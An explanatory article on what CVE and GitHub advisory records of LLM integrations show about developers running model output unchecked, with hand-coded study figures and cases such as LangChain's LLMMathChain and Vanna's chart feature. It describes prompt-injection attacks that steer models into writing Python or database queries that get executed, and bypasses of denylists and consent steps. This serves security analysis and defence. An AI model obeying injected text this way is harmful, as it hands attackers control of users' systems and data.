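# What vulnerability records of LLM integrations reveal about developer trust in model output

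## How model output reaches code that acts on it, and what a vulnerability record contains

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many open-source projects are now LLM integrations, meaning that they send text to a model and use its reply in their own operation. Sometimes they only show the reply to a person, but often they run it as a program or send it to a database, and then a bad reply can do damage. If someone finds a way to cause that damage on purpose, the flaw may end up in a public vulnerability record, a short structured notice that identifies the software and describes the problem. These records are useful evidence of how far developers trusted model output, but interpreting them takes some knowledge of how the software works and who writes the records.

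### One request, from question to chart

Suppose an employee asks a data tool for a chart of last year's revenue by region. The steps below follow the design of Vanna, an open-source Python library for querying databases in plain language, as SC Media described it in 2024.

1. The program builds a prompt. It joins the employee's question to instructions that the developers wrote in advance, which ask the model for a database query.
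2. The model returns a query in SQL, the standard database language. The program sends it to the database and gets back rows of figures.
3. The program obtains a few lines of Python from the model for drawing those figures.
4. The program hands the Python to `exec`, a built-in function that runs whatever code it receives. A chart appears.

Nothing went wrong in this example. For most of the process, the model's answer was only text, which the program could have logged or discarded. It took effect at two points, when the database executed the query and when `exec` ran the Python. Security researchers call such a point a sink, a term from the study of conventional software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional attack as starting from input that the attacker controls, passing through the program's logic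 and ending at a sensitive sink. An LLM integration puts a model in the middle of that chain.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guidance page from a non-profit that advises developers on security, lists several sinks: system shells, browsers, database queries, file paths and email templates. All of these could do harm long before anyone connected a model to them. `exec` runs both charting code and code that deletes files, with whatever rights the program has. Whether it receives harmful code depends on the model's output, which in turn depends on what went into the prompt.

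### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data and steers it as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This is an indirect injection because the candidate never had access to the system. David C attributes the problem to models having no separate channel for instructions and for data, since they only predict the next piece of a single run of text.

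In the chart tool, some of the model's input comes from the employee. If the program also puts query results into the prompt for the charting code, the input can include text from anyone who can write to the database, such as a customer who once filled in the company-name field of a sign-up form. The developers' instructions are in the same prompt, but the model is not guaranteed to prioritize them. The model's output therefore deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in its input.

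David C cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who is not allowed to run Python on a company's server should not be able to do so through the model. OWASP similarly compares unchecked output to giving users indirect access to extra functions. Training a model to favour its developers' instructions, or marking which parts of the prompt are data, can make an attack harder, but David C thinks such measures cannot remove the risk.

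### The comparison with SQL injection

In ordinary SQL injection, an attacker types database syntax into a form field and the program pastes it into a query. In second-order SQL injection, the program first stores the attacker's text, which does no harm at that point. The harm occurs later, when another part of the program fetches the text, treats it as the company's own data because it came from the company's database, and builds a query from it.

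MITRE, a US non-profit, makes this comparison in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. According to a note in *CWE-1426*, the entry on unvalidated output from generative AI, many real-world prompt injection vulnerabilities look like typical injection attacks, except that the dangerous input comes from the model instead of directly from the adversary. The model plays the same role as the database in second-order injection, because it takes in hostile text and returns output that looks as if it came from inside the system.

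David C thinks comparisons with SQL injection are dangerous, mainly because parameterised queries can prevent SQL injection. The developer fixes the statement in advance, and the database treats user input only as values. Models have no equivalent safeguard and may never have one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider without them can exploit.

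MITRE's note and David C's argument disagree less than they appear to, because they concern different parts of the system. MITRE's note is about the sink, the code that acts on model output, where developers can use defences developed over decades. David C is writing about the model, which lacks such established defences, and he advises using safeguards that don't involve a model to limit what the system can do.

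The comparison is less exact in one respect at the sink, because parameterised queries need a statement written beforehand, and in the chart tool the model writes the whole statement. OWASP's advice to parameterise every database operation involving model output works well when the model supplies a value, such as the name of a region, but does little when it supplies the query. The developer then has to restrict which queries may run, or what the database account can access.

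### Authoritative output and trust assumptions

Model output is authoritative when a program acts on it without an independent check or limit. A prompt instruction to write safe charting code is not an independent check, because injected text can override it. A limit can work without a check. For example, a program that runs the Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the code can reach, does not need to check whether the code is hostile.

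Any code that uses model output has a trust assumption, meaning what must be true of the output for that code to be safe. A chart tool that runs model output with `exec` on the company's server is safe only if the model never returns harmful Python, whatever text anyone gets into its prompt. In a sandbox with no secrets and no network access, the same call needs only a weaker assumption, roughly that nothing the code can do there matters much. A reviewer can identify the assumption from the source code and the way the software runs, without asking the developer.

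OWASP defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it passes to other components. It treats overreliance, which concerns the accuracy and appropriateness of the output, as a separate problem. A board that believes the wrong revenue figure in a generated chart is an example of overreliance. Only improper output handling concerns the boundary between the model and the code that acts on its output, as when a generated query empties the revenue table.

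Ma and colleagues sorted their cases into five groups by how the software used the output. The right-hand column below states the trust assumption behind each use when the program applies no check or limit.

| Use of output | Sink | What must be true of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Run as code | An interpreter or shell | It never contains harmful code |
| Run as a query | A database | It never reads or changes data outside the user's rights |
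| Turned into a tool call | A function with outside effects, such as writing a file | It selects only suitable tools, with harmless arguments |
| Displayed | A browser or other interface that interprets HTML or Markdown | It contains no active content, such as a script |
| Parsed | Code that converts text into structured data and passes it on | It has the expected form and triggers nothing else |

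The chart tool involves two of these, the query and the code. The categories overlap a little, because a program usually has to parse a tool call before making it, and the tool may itself run code. Display is risky because a browser executes scripts that it finds in a page, so an attacker who can get a script into the model's answer can run it in the reader's browser. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. Display is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because showing text seems harmless.

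### Who writes the records, and what goes into them

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry with a unique number that identifies one disclosed vulnerability. The CVE Program authorises other organisations to assign these numbers and publish records, including software suppliers, open-source foundations, security researchers and companies that run bug bounties. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counted more than 530 of these numbering authorities in August. One of them, the code-hosting company GitHub, had already published over 7,000 identifiers that year.

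The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority with the most fitting scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a number. If that authority refuses, or doesn't respond within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, the decision moves to others. So a record's author may be the developer or somebody the developer disagrees with. There is a formal procedure for disagreements, and a contested record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation.

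The rules require an affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description and at least one public reference. They recommend listing fixed versions, but do not require a severity score or an explanation of why the developer wrote the code that way. This version took effect on 25 August 2026 and is not retroactive, so authorities wrote the records from 2023 to 2025 under earlier rules.

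Two rules affect counts of vulnerability records. Authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not one. A library whose manual warns that it runs model-written code might therefore never get a record for doing so. When a fix proves incomplete, the authority may issue a new record number or reuse the old one, so the number of records only roughly indicates how many fixes failed.

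A GitHub security advisory (GHSA) contains similar information in a form more useful to programmers. Each advisory has its own identifier. According to GitHub, its contents include a description, a severity level, the affected package, and the affected and patched versions, with optional workarounds and credits. Advisories come from projects on GitHub, outside databases and volunteers. GitHub's staff check "reviewed" advisories for validity, while GitHub automatically imports "unreviewed" ones from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that republishes CVE records and adds analysis.

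Two vulnerability records concern Vanna's chart feature. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* lists the assigner as JFrog, a software company whose researchers had also publicised the flaw, and links to a matching GitHub advisory. The description, which also appears in NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, attributes the problem to prompt injection, in which an attacker can alter the prompt so that the library runs arbitrary Python instead of charting code. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), a copy of the second record with a link to the bounty platform huntr, gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first places the fault at the model's input and the second places it at the sink, so a record contains somebody's diagnosis as well as the facts.

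Most records also carry labels and scores:

- **CWE labels** give the type of flaw. CWE-94, for instance, is code injection and CWE-79 is cross-site scripting. MITRE has labels specific to AI, including CWE-1426 for unvalidated output (which it discourages analysts from using), but MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of AI-related weaknesses notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to flaws common in all kinds of software.
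- **Severity levels** run from low to critical under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They grade how bad a flaw is, and a careless developer and a careful but unlucky one can receive the same score.
- **Exploitation estimates** (EPSS) give the probability that somebody will exploit the flaw within 30 days. For the JFrog record, the estimate fell from about 5% to 4% in July 2025.

Bug bounties affect which flaws reach the records. A bounty programme pays researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, and one such programme, huntr, specialises in AI and machine-learning software. Because researchers are paid for what they find there, projects on huntr's list have probably had closer scrutiny than projects off it. A project may have many records only because many people examined it.

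### Flaws that involve a model and flaws that do not

None of these fields shows whether a model was involved in the attack. A code-injection label, for example, applies both to a program that runs what a model wrote and to one that runs what an attacker sent directly. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found no structured indicator of model involvement in GitHub's advisories and had to classify packages by hand.

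Many flaws in LLM projects have nothing to do with trust in output. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2024-11394 in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library. An attacker could craft a model file that ran the attacker's code when someone loaded it, before the model produced any output. Security researchers knew about the underlying mistake, rebuilding program objects from an untrusted file, well before LLMs existed.

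Ma and colleagues use the term LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability only for a flaw that an attacker cannot exploit unless a language model is involved. A practical test is whether the attack would still work without the model. The malicious file would, so it falls outside the definition. The attack on the chart tool would fail because nothing would turn the poisoned prompt into Python. Even when an attack needs the model, the flaw is in the surrounding software. The CVE Board's minutes record a similar point from its AI working group, that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

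### What the code did and what its author believed

A record of an LLM-in-the-loop flaw, read together with the patch, can establish that a program ran model output unchecked, but not what the developer thought about it. For example, the same line passing generated Python to `exec`, and the same vulnerability record, could come from developers with different expectations. One may never have considered that the prompt could contain hostile text, while another may have considered it and expected the model to resist. A third may have thought containment was the job of whoever installs the library, and a fourth may have written a demonstration that other people then put into production.

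MITRE guesses that developers may rely on input filters and the model's training, assuming that these work better than they do. That is plausible, but it is a general remark in a catalogue entry and is not based on a survey. Better evidence has to come from what maintainers said when someone reported a flaw.

A sandbox does not prove that its author distrusted the model, since developers also isolate generated code to stop accidental errors from crashing a server. A project that checked model output properly from the start has no flaw of this kind to report, so it never enters the records. A trust assumption is a property of code, so a reader can identify it from the code and the advisory without knowing whether anyone consciously held it.

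## How often the records show model output being trusted

Three groups of researchers have read vulnerability records by hand, and their work supports figures from about 1% to 29% for how often developers trusted model output. The figure depends on which records they started from and what they counted as a case. Counting records that carry an official label for the problem would be easier, but the label MITRE added to its catalogue in 2024 appears on almost none of them, partly because MITRE advises analysts not to use it.

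### The official label

The label CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, applies when a product uses a generative model but does not properly check that the output fits the product's security, content or privacy policy. A working group on AI drafted the entry in June and July 2024. MITRE published it on 16 July because it decided that releasing the entry quickly and adding to it later would help people more than a long wait.

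MITRE classes the label as "discouraged" for real vulnerabilities because the entry may change substantially and people often misinterpret it. It advises analysts to look for a better-known underlying flaw and use that flaw's label instead. MITRE suggests CWE-94 (code injection) when model output goes directly into something that executes code, and CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping) when the product should have escaped the output. For most prompt injection attacks, it suggests CWE-77 (command injection). Vanna's chart feature would come under CWE-94.

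This is good advice for developers, but it doesn't help anyone trying to count cases of trusted model output. If analysts follow it, they will record those cases as conventional injection flaws, and CWE-1426 will contain only the cases that people file there against the advice.

In July 2026 GCVE, a European index that republishes CVE records, listed only three records under MITRE's label, all from 2025. Microsoft applied the label to CVE-2025-62453, which let an attacker bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code. Mattermost, which makes workplace chat software, applied it to the other two. The label fits CVE-2025-31363 reasonably well, because an AI plugin did not restrict which domains the model could contact, so a user could extract data through prompt injection. The label is harder to explain for CVE-2025-55074, an access-permission flaw that let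 users find out when others had read a channel. Its description has nothing about model output. None of the three scored above 5 out of 10 for severity.

The index still showed CWE-1426 as discouraged. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of the catalogue came out on 28 October 2026, with major changes to more than a thousand entries. MITRE lists none to the name, description or relationships of CWE-1426.

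Analysts may freely use a neighbouring label, CWE-1427, for prompts built so that the model fails to distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's text. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page listed 19 records on 15 October 2026. The label places the fault at the model's input, even if the damage happened where the output was used. One of the 19 records concerns MoviePilot, a media-automization program in which the model could call a tool that ran operating-system commands. Someone searching under the label for unchecked output would miss this record, although it is relevant.

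MITRE's *CWE-1448*, a grouping of AI-related weaknesses from April 2026, includes both labels alongside ordinary ones such as code injection. MITRE notes there that people still struggle to distinguish attacks on AI systems from the weaknesses that make them possible. The two labels together covered 22 records across all software, fewer than researchers found by manual reading in 77 projects.

### Which records the researchers read

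Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified those 77 projects in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They searched GitHub for software that people use to build, run or extend LLMs. They kept projects with more than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity), an update within the past year and more than 30 issues, which left 567 after a manual check. They gathered vulnerability reports for these projects from public databases, the bounty platform huntr and four security companies, and dropped duplicates, irrelevant reports and any from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The remaining 529 vulnerabilities were all in 77 of the projects.

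Ma and colleagues took all 230 open-source components listed on huntr and searched three databases for matching records. To avoid false matches, they used only the field that names the affected component, not mentions in the description. They found 3,790 records, or 2,888 after merging duplicates.

The AI bounty list has 11 categories, which include agents and inference engines, but also web servers, data science and general Python and C/C++ software. Many of these components presumably never call a language model, so we would expect only a low share of the flaws to involve one. In the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues read the low share as evidence of "prevalent misclassification" in vulnerability databases. That seems too strong, because the researchers had collected these records based on whether the affected software was on the list, and the databases had not classified them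 as LLM flaws.

Shifat and colleagues searched the text of GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 that matched. Because a keyword can appear in an advisory about something else, they checked all 133 affected packages. They judged 84 to be LLM software, 16 to be common supporting infrastructure, such as vector databases, and 33 to have little to do with LLMs. They excluded the 35 advisories for those 33 packages and drew 100 at random from the remaining 260.

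These choices affect the percentages because they determine which records are counted. Ma and colleagues might have included a flaw in a general-purpose web server in their denominator, while Wang and colleagues would have excluded the project and Shifat and colleagues would probably not have found the advisory.

### What counted as a case

Wang and colleagues use the category "generative output validation errors" for flaws in which a program improperly validates generated code, queries or web content before using it in a sensitive operation. They attribute these flaws to systems treating model output as inherently trustworthy.

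The first version of their paper lists 28 of the 529 vulnerabilities (5.3%) in this category. The revision lists 24 (4.5%), with the total unchanged. The researchers counted flaws in loading model files and prompt templates separately, because those involve the model itself or its input. They also found 91 conventional injection flaws in the same projects, nearly four times the number involving model output.

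Ma and colleagues revised their count much more. They first included any flaw in which the model was the attack's entry point, an intermediate link or the target, and found 205 cases in 2,888 records (7.1%). Under that rule, an ordinary file-handling bug could count if it let an attacker tamper with a model, even though the model took no part in the attack. The revision includes only LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in the strict sense, where the attack needs a model, which leaves 41 (1.4%). The records were the same, so the tighter rule probably explains most of the drop. They also report that only 11 of the 1,229 records in another research dataset (0.9%) needed a model for exploitation.

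Shifat and colleagues labeled the advisories with risks from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, allowing more than one label per advisory. Three of the labels relate to trust in model output: prompt injection (18 advisories), improper output handling (12) and excessive agency (20), which means the model has more autonomy or permissions than is safe.

A single attack can involve all of these. Adding the three counts gives 50, but that counts some advisories two or three times. Ten advisories have both prompt injection and improper output handling, ten have prompt injection and excessive agency, and eight have improper output handling and excessive agency. Seven have all three labels. Subtracting the pairs also removes those seven once too often, so they have to go back in:

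18 + 12 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 29

Of the 100 advisories, 29 have at least one of the three labels. Five have only prompt injection out of the three, nine have only excessive agency, and one has only improper output handling. When the coders found improper output handling, they nearly always also found a way for an attacker to influence the output, a tool with too much power, or both.

Of the 29 advisories, the 12 with the improper-output-handling label bear more directly on trust in model output, although a different coder might have given some of the other 17 that label too. Not all 29 should be described as cases of trusted output, because an advisory with only the excessive-agency label might mainly concern a tool's permissions, and one with only the prompt-injection label might describe an attack on the model's behaviour that never reached a dangerous sink.

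The largest category in the sample was supply chain risk, with 44 advisories. Shifat and colleagues define it as risk from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies. Another 17 advisories involved uncontrolled consumption of resources, such as requests that exhaust a server.

Shifat and colleagues also compared their labels with the official ones. CWE-77 (command injection), which MITRE recommends for most prompt injection attacks, appears on 11 advisories in the sample, but they labeled only four of those as improper output handling. Counting CWE-77 labels would therefore have found more irrelevant advisories than relevant ones and missed most of the 12 with improper output handling.

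### How far the coders agreed

When a category has only 12 or 24 members, a few borderline decisions can change the result noticeably. The usual check is to have two people label the same records independently and see how often they agree, but simple agreement is misleading for rare labels. Suppose two people each put a label on 12 of 100 advisories at random. They would still agree on about 79 of the 100, mostly because neither had used the label. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

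κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

Wang and colleagues had two coders, with three and five years of experience in security research, label the records. On a pilot tenth of the records, their kappa was 0.65. They then clarified the guidelines, labelled another tenth and reached 0.91. Kappa stayed above 0.8 for the full set, and a third researcher helped settle disagreements. The later scores suggest the labelling was consistent, but the coders initially disagreed on how to classify some of the reports, so another team with its own guidelines might well have arrived at a number other than 24.

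Shifat and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76 before discussion and a score of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that estimates chance agreement in a way that penalises rare labels less. Both scores can describe the same labelling. For example, if each coder uses a label on 12 of 100 advisories and they disagree on about five, kappa is about 0.76 and AC1 is about 0.94. Kappa is lower because five disagreements are a lot for a label used only 12 times, even though they are a small share of all 100 advisories. This is only an illustration, since the published scores cover the labelling as a whole.

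Random sampling also adds uncertainty. As estimates for all 260 advisories, the 12% could be off by about five percentage points in either direction and the 29% by about seven.

For the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues reported spending 240 hours manually inspecting 2,888 records, or about five minutes each. In that time, the reader was supposed to review the description, the patch and any demonstration of the attack, and trace the complete path of execution. Five minutes seems short for deciding whether a model was essential to an attack on an agent framework, though it is plenty for a memory error in a numerical library. The first version's description of that step gives no agreement score. Five people coded the records for the revision, and the 41 cases that still counted under the stricter definition are probably the clearer ones.

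### Six percentages

The figures so far, in order of size, are:

| Share | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 11 of 1,229 | Records in another research dataset that an attacker could exploit only with a model | Ma and colleagues, revised |
| 1.4% | 41 of 2,888 | The same test for records on components from huntr's list | Ma and colleagues, revised |
| 4.5% | 24 of 529 | Vulnerabilities in popular LLM projects caused by poor validation of output | Wang and colleagues, revised |
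| 7.1% | 205 of 2,888 | Records from huntr's list in which the model was entry point, link or target | Ma and colleagues, first version |
| 12% | 12 of 100 | LLM-related advisories with the label for improper output handling | Shifat and colleagues |
| 29% | 29 of 100 | The same advisories with any of the three labels related to trust | Calculated from Shifat and colleagues |

The 1.4% figure is the relevant one for someone who maintains a broad collection of AI and data-science software and wants to know what share of its recorded flaws depends on a model. For a reviewer who only deals with LLM projects, 4.5% or 12% is more relevant. The 29% figure helps in deciding how many advisories to read closely, because it includes nearly everything that might involve trusted output.

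The two groups selected their records differently and used different categories, and either difference could account for the gap between 4.5% and 12%. The share may also have risen, since the advisories that Shifat and colleagues coded are more recent and software that acts on model output became more common in that time.

Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 LLM services that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 45.6% were running versions with at least one known, remotely exploitable vulnerability. This figure does not measure trust in model output, because it covers vulnerabilities of every kind. More than 90% of the affected services ran one of a few projects, including Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, so the figure mostly reflects how slowly people update popular software.

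### What the software did with the output

The hand-coded cases also show where trusted output ended up. Ma and colleagues divided their 41 cases among the five uses of output already described. Wang and colleagues sorted their 24 cases by what the prompt injection led to. The two groupings are similar enough for a rough comparison.

| Use of output | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
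| Run as code or a command | 20 (49%) | 11 (46%) |
| Run as a database query | 7 (17%) | 5 (21%) |
| Turned into a tool call or other action | 7 (17%) | 5 (21%) |
| Displayed | 4 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Parsed | 3 (7%) | No separate category |

Of the five cases from Wang and colleagues in the third row, four are file manipulation and one is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. Some of these might fall into a different row under the other scheme.

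In both studies, nearly half of the cases involve running model output as code, and about a fifth involve database queries. The studies don't independently confirm each other, though, because both relied heavily on huntr and include some of the same flaws. One is CVE-2024-8309, a LangChain flaw involving database queries, which both papers use as an example.

The large share for code may reflect what gets reported rather than where developers were most careless. A flaw that lets an attacker run programs on a server is serious and easy to demonstrate, so researchers have good reason to look for and report it. Someone who notices that a chat window displays a model's answer unsafely may not report it, or may file an ordinary bug report. Parsing flaws are probably the easiest to miss, since the parser often does nothing visible.

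Severity follows the same pattern. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of their 41 cases (51.2%) were critical, compared with about a fifth of all the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. Running arbitrary code is among the worst outcomes in severity scoring, so the many cases of code execution probably explain much of the difference. The three records under CWE-1426 scored 5, 3 and 3, so relying on them alone would have made these flaws look mild.

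It is less clear how much more severe these flaws are than others, because Ma and colleagues report gaps of 15.5 and 30.3 in the revised paper's abstract but 28.8 and 35.1 in its body. The discrepancy does not affect the 51.2%. With only 41 cases, though, rescoring a single record would change the critical share by more than two percentage points.

### How flaws get into these samples

Bug bounties clearly influenced these samples. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied (348 of 529) came from huntr. This somewhat overstates huntr's share, because when a vulnerability also appeared in another source, the researchers kept only huntr's copy. Ma and colleagues used huntr's list to decide which software to consider.

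The number of vulnerabilities per project suggests where security researchers have focused. Wang and colleagues found an average of 11.3 in tools for logging and operating LLM systems, compared with 3.4 in agent frameworks and 1.3 in plugins and tool-calling software. Logging tools may have more because they tend to have web dashboards with user accounts, roles and shared data, which security researchers have long experience in testing. Agent frameworks might be expected to have the most trouble with model output, since they exist to act on it. The low numbers for ag
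 frameworks and plugins could mean that they were safer, but they could equally mean that fewer people had tested them, or that people hadn't yet worked out what to test.

All of this evidence concerns popular software. Wang and colleagues required projects to have at least 1,000 stars, and tools that companies write for internal use rarely get CVE records. It's unclear which way this biases the results, because popular projects have more people checking the code but also more features and more connections to other systems.

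Shifat and colleagues used a keyword search to find advisories, and checking the packages showed that 35 of the 295 results (12%) affected software with little connection to LLMs. The researchers acknowledge that the search may also have missed relevant advisories, which is harder to measure. For example, an advisory for a data-analysis tool might describe code injection without mentioning that a model wrote the code, so no keyword would find it.

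The most serious gap is that none of the percentages comes with a count of safe integrations. *Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, gives some idea of how many projects are missing from the records. It covers 89 popular open-source applications that would largely stop working without an LLM, and every GitHub advisory published for them up to June 2025. Only ten of the applications had any advisories, 21 in total. Some of the other 79 may check model output carefully, or never pass it to anything dangerous. Others may have flaws that nobody has looked for, or that the maintainers fixed without publishing an advisory. Some may also have no record because they openly document that they run generated code.

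The share of records that involve trusted model output reveals little about how many projects trust it. If 100 projects all run model output unchecked, and each has one record for that and 20 for ordinary bugs, trusted output accounts for 100 of 2,100 records, or 4.8%. If only five of 100 projects run output unchecked, and each of those five has one record for it while all 100 have one record for an ordinary bug, the share is 5 of 105, which is also 4.8%. The 4.5% that Wang and colleagues found could come from either kind of group, or from anything in between.

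### Records from 2026

The number of vulnerability records grew rapidly in 2026, after the researchers had collected most or all of their material. According to GCVE in mid-October, one security company, VulnCheck, had issued 6,106 CVE records in the previous 180 days, about 34 a day. At least four of the 19 records labeled prompt injection date from August to October.

A single project can now have more advisories than an entire earlier sample. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers 470 advisories for OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents, while Shifat and colleagues found 295 across all of GitHub in about a year. OpenClaw would make up 61% of the two sets combined, so any percentage calculated from them would mostly reflect the habits of one project and the people testing it. The OpenClaw analysis sorts advisories by the part of the system they affect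 and the technique an attacker would use, which helps find weak points but doesn't produce a figure comparable to the 1.4% or the 12%.

The surge in records could raise or lower the share that involves trusted model output, and it is hard to predict which. If most of the new records are for memory errors and missing login checks, the share will fall even if developers are no more careful with model output. It could rise if most are for agents.

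Some of the new records also describe cases where developers had put a safeguard between the model and the sink, but it failed. MoviePilot had a denylist of dangerous commands that an attacker could get around. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, asked a person for consent before running Python, but an attacker could bypass that step. Some OpenClaw advisories concern parsing failures in the component that applies its rules on running commands. Wang and colleagues' category of improperly validated output can include both failed and missing checks. A higher share of such records in 2026 could therefore come from developers who had started to distrust model output but were not yet good at containing it.

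## Cases in which model output was run as code or as a database query

Ma and colleagues identified 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 27 of which came from running model output as code or as a database query. The five records below, from four open-source projects, show how such flaws arise. The developers mostly wanted something simple from the model, such as a sum or a chart, but they passed its output to an interpreter or database that could do far more.

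| Record | Published | Feature | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | April 2023 | LangChain's LLMMathChain | Python for a sum |
| CVE-2024-5565 | May 2024 | Vanna's chart generation | Python for a chart |
| CVE-2024-8309 | October 2024 | LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain | A graph database query |
| CVE-2024-12909 | March 2025 | LlamaIndex's FinanceChatLlamaPack | An SQL query |
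| CVE-2025-46725 | May 2025 | Langroid's LanceDocChatAgent | A calculation on a table |

### LLMMathChain

LangChain is an open-source framework that supplies ready-made parts for LLM applications. One of these, LLMMathChain, solved maths problems stated in words, a task the models of the time did badly. A sample prompt in LangChain's *LLM Math*, an early documentation page, begins: "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math." The model wrote a short Python program to compute the answer, such as two lines for a power of 13. LangChain ran the program and returned whatever it printed.

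The developers had considered whether to trust the model's arithmetic and decided not to, so they had it write code instead. They then ran that code without checking it. This probably made the answers more accurate, but a bad reply could now do damage as well as give a wrong answer.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), prompt injection could make LangChain execute arbitrary code in versions up to 0.0.131. LangChain passed the model's output to `exec`, as Vanna's chart feature did. This was safe only if the model answered every question with a program that did only arithmetic, even when users tried to get other code from it. MITRE's part of the record has no severity score, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a score of 9.8 out of 10 in February 2025.

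The fix replaced the Python interpreter with numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. In a commit message attached to a copy of LangChain's sample notebook *Agent Benchmarking*, the developer explained that "for a calculator tool, only mathematical expressions should be permitted." The developer had tested the new version on a small set of maths problems and got the same score as before. On those problems, the ability to run any Python program had added risk without improving the answers.

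In September 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) described arbitrary code execution in LangChain through the evaluation function of numexpr, the narrower evaluator. LangChain has since deprecated the whole feature. Its current reference page, *LLMMathChain*, recommends building an agent with a calculator tool instead. The example tool on that page takes a single line of mathematics and still evaluates it with numexpr.

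### Vanna's charts

JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) reports that Vanna, which connects a model to a database, ran model-written Python to produce charts. Charts were on by default, so a developer who called Vanna's main `ask` function to get some numbers also ran that Python unless they had switched charts off. JFrog's researchers had expected to find SQL injection because of the database connection, but the chart feature surprised them.

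Vanna built the chart prompt from the user's question, the SQL query and a description of the resulting table, and told the model to reply with only Python code. Before running the reply, Vanna passed it through a function named `_sanitize_plotly_code` (Plotly is the charting library). JFrog's injected code still ran, so the function did not restrict the program to drawing charts.

The design was safe only if the model wrote nothing but charting code, no matter who was asking. According to GitLab's copy of the second Vanna record, an attacker who got other code into the model's reply could gain full control of the server. GitLab scores the first Vanna record at 8.1 and LLMMathChain at 9.8. The ratings behind the two scores differ only in the difficulty of the attack, which the scorers considered higher for Vanna.

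Vanna's maintainer responded with a *Hardening Guide*, which explains that the default settings are for quickly setting up a personal assistant or a proof of concept. It advises developers who offer Vanna to other people to add a login system, use a database account with suitably narrow permissions and run the charting code in a sandbox.

They can also override the function that asks the model for charting code so that it returns nothing. Vanna then draws the chart using fixed rules. The library therefore did not need generated code to produce a chart, although the model could presumably produce a better or more varied one.

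In May 2026, GitLab's entry still listed no solution for the flaw. It listed all versions up to 0.5.5 as affected, but 0.5.5 may only have been the newest version when the entry was written. A 2026 record describes the same design in Vanna 2.0.

### GraphCypherQAChain

A graph database stores items and the links between them, so it suits questions such as which suppliers two companies share. LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain lets people ask these questions in plain language. A language model translates the question into Cypher, a query language for graph databases. LangChain runs the query, and the model puts the result into words.

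Running a model's output as a database query is safe only if the model writes only queries that the person asking is entitled to run. According to MITRE's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024), a record that huntr assigned, an attacker could extract sensitive data, alter it, delete all of it, or reach the data of other customers who share the same database.

Analysts disagreed widely about how serious the flaw was. Huntr scored it 4.9, as a difficult local attack with limited effects. NVD scored it 9.8, as an easy attack over the network with severe effects. In *CVE-2024-8309*, Red Hat, which distributes open-source software to businesses, lists the lower score and rates the impact as low because the documentation already told developers to control access to the database and an attacker would need an application that accepted user input.

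Both scores are defensible because LangChain is a library, and the danger depends on what developers build with it. The risk is low if an analyst working alone uses the chain to explore a test database, but the same code behind a public chatbot, with an administrator's database password, could easily deserve a 9.8. Red Hat also assumes that developers read and followed the documentation.

The records also disagree about the fix. Huntr lists versions before 0.3.0 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) recommends upgrading to 0.2.0 or above, but its description lists version 0.2.5 as vulnerable. A developer running 0.2.5 could therefore follow GitLab's advice and still have the flaw.

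Both entries link to code changes without describing them. LangChain's current reference page, *GraphCypherQAChain*, shows a setting that developers must switch on to acknowledge that the chain can make dangerous requests. It is unclear whether this setting was the fix for the CVE. It makes the risk harder to overlook, but once a developer switches it on, a generated query can do as much as before. LangChain relies on the database account's permissions for protection, and advises developers to grant only those the account needs.

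### Why parameterised queries do not help

Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, have a placeholder for the user's value, as in `SELECT revenue FROM sales WHERE region = ?`. If a user types SQL commands instead of a region, the database treats them as a region name and finds no match.

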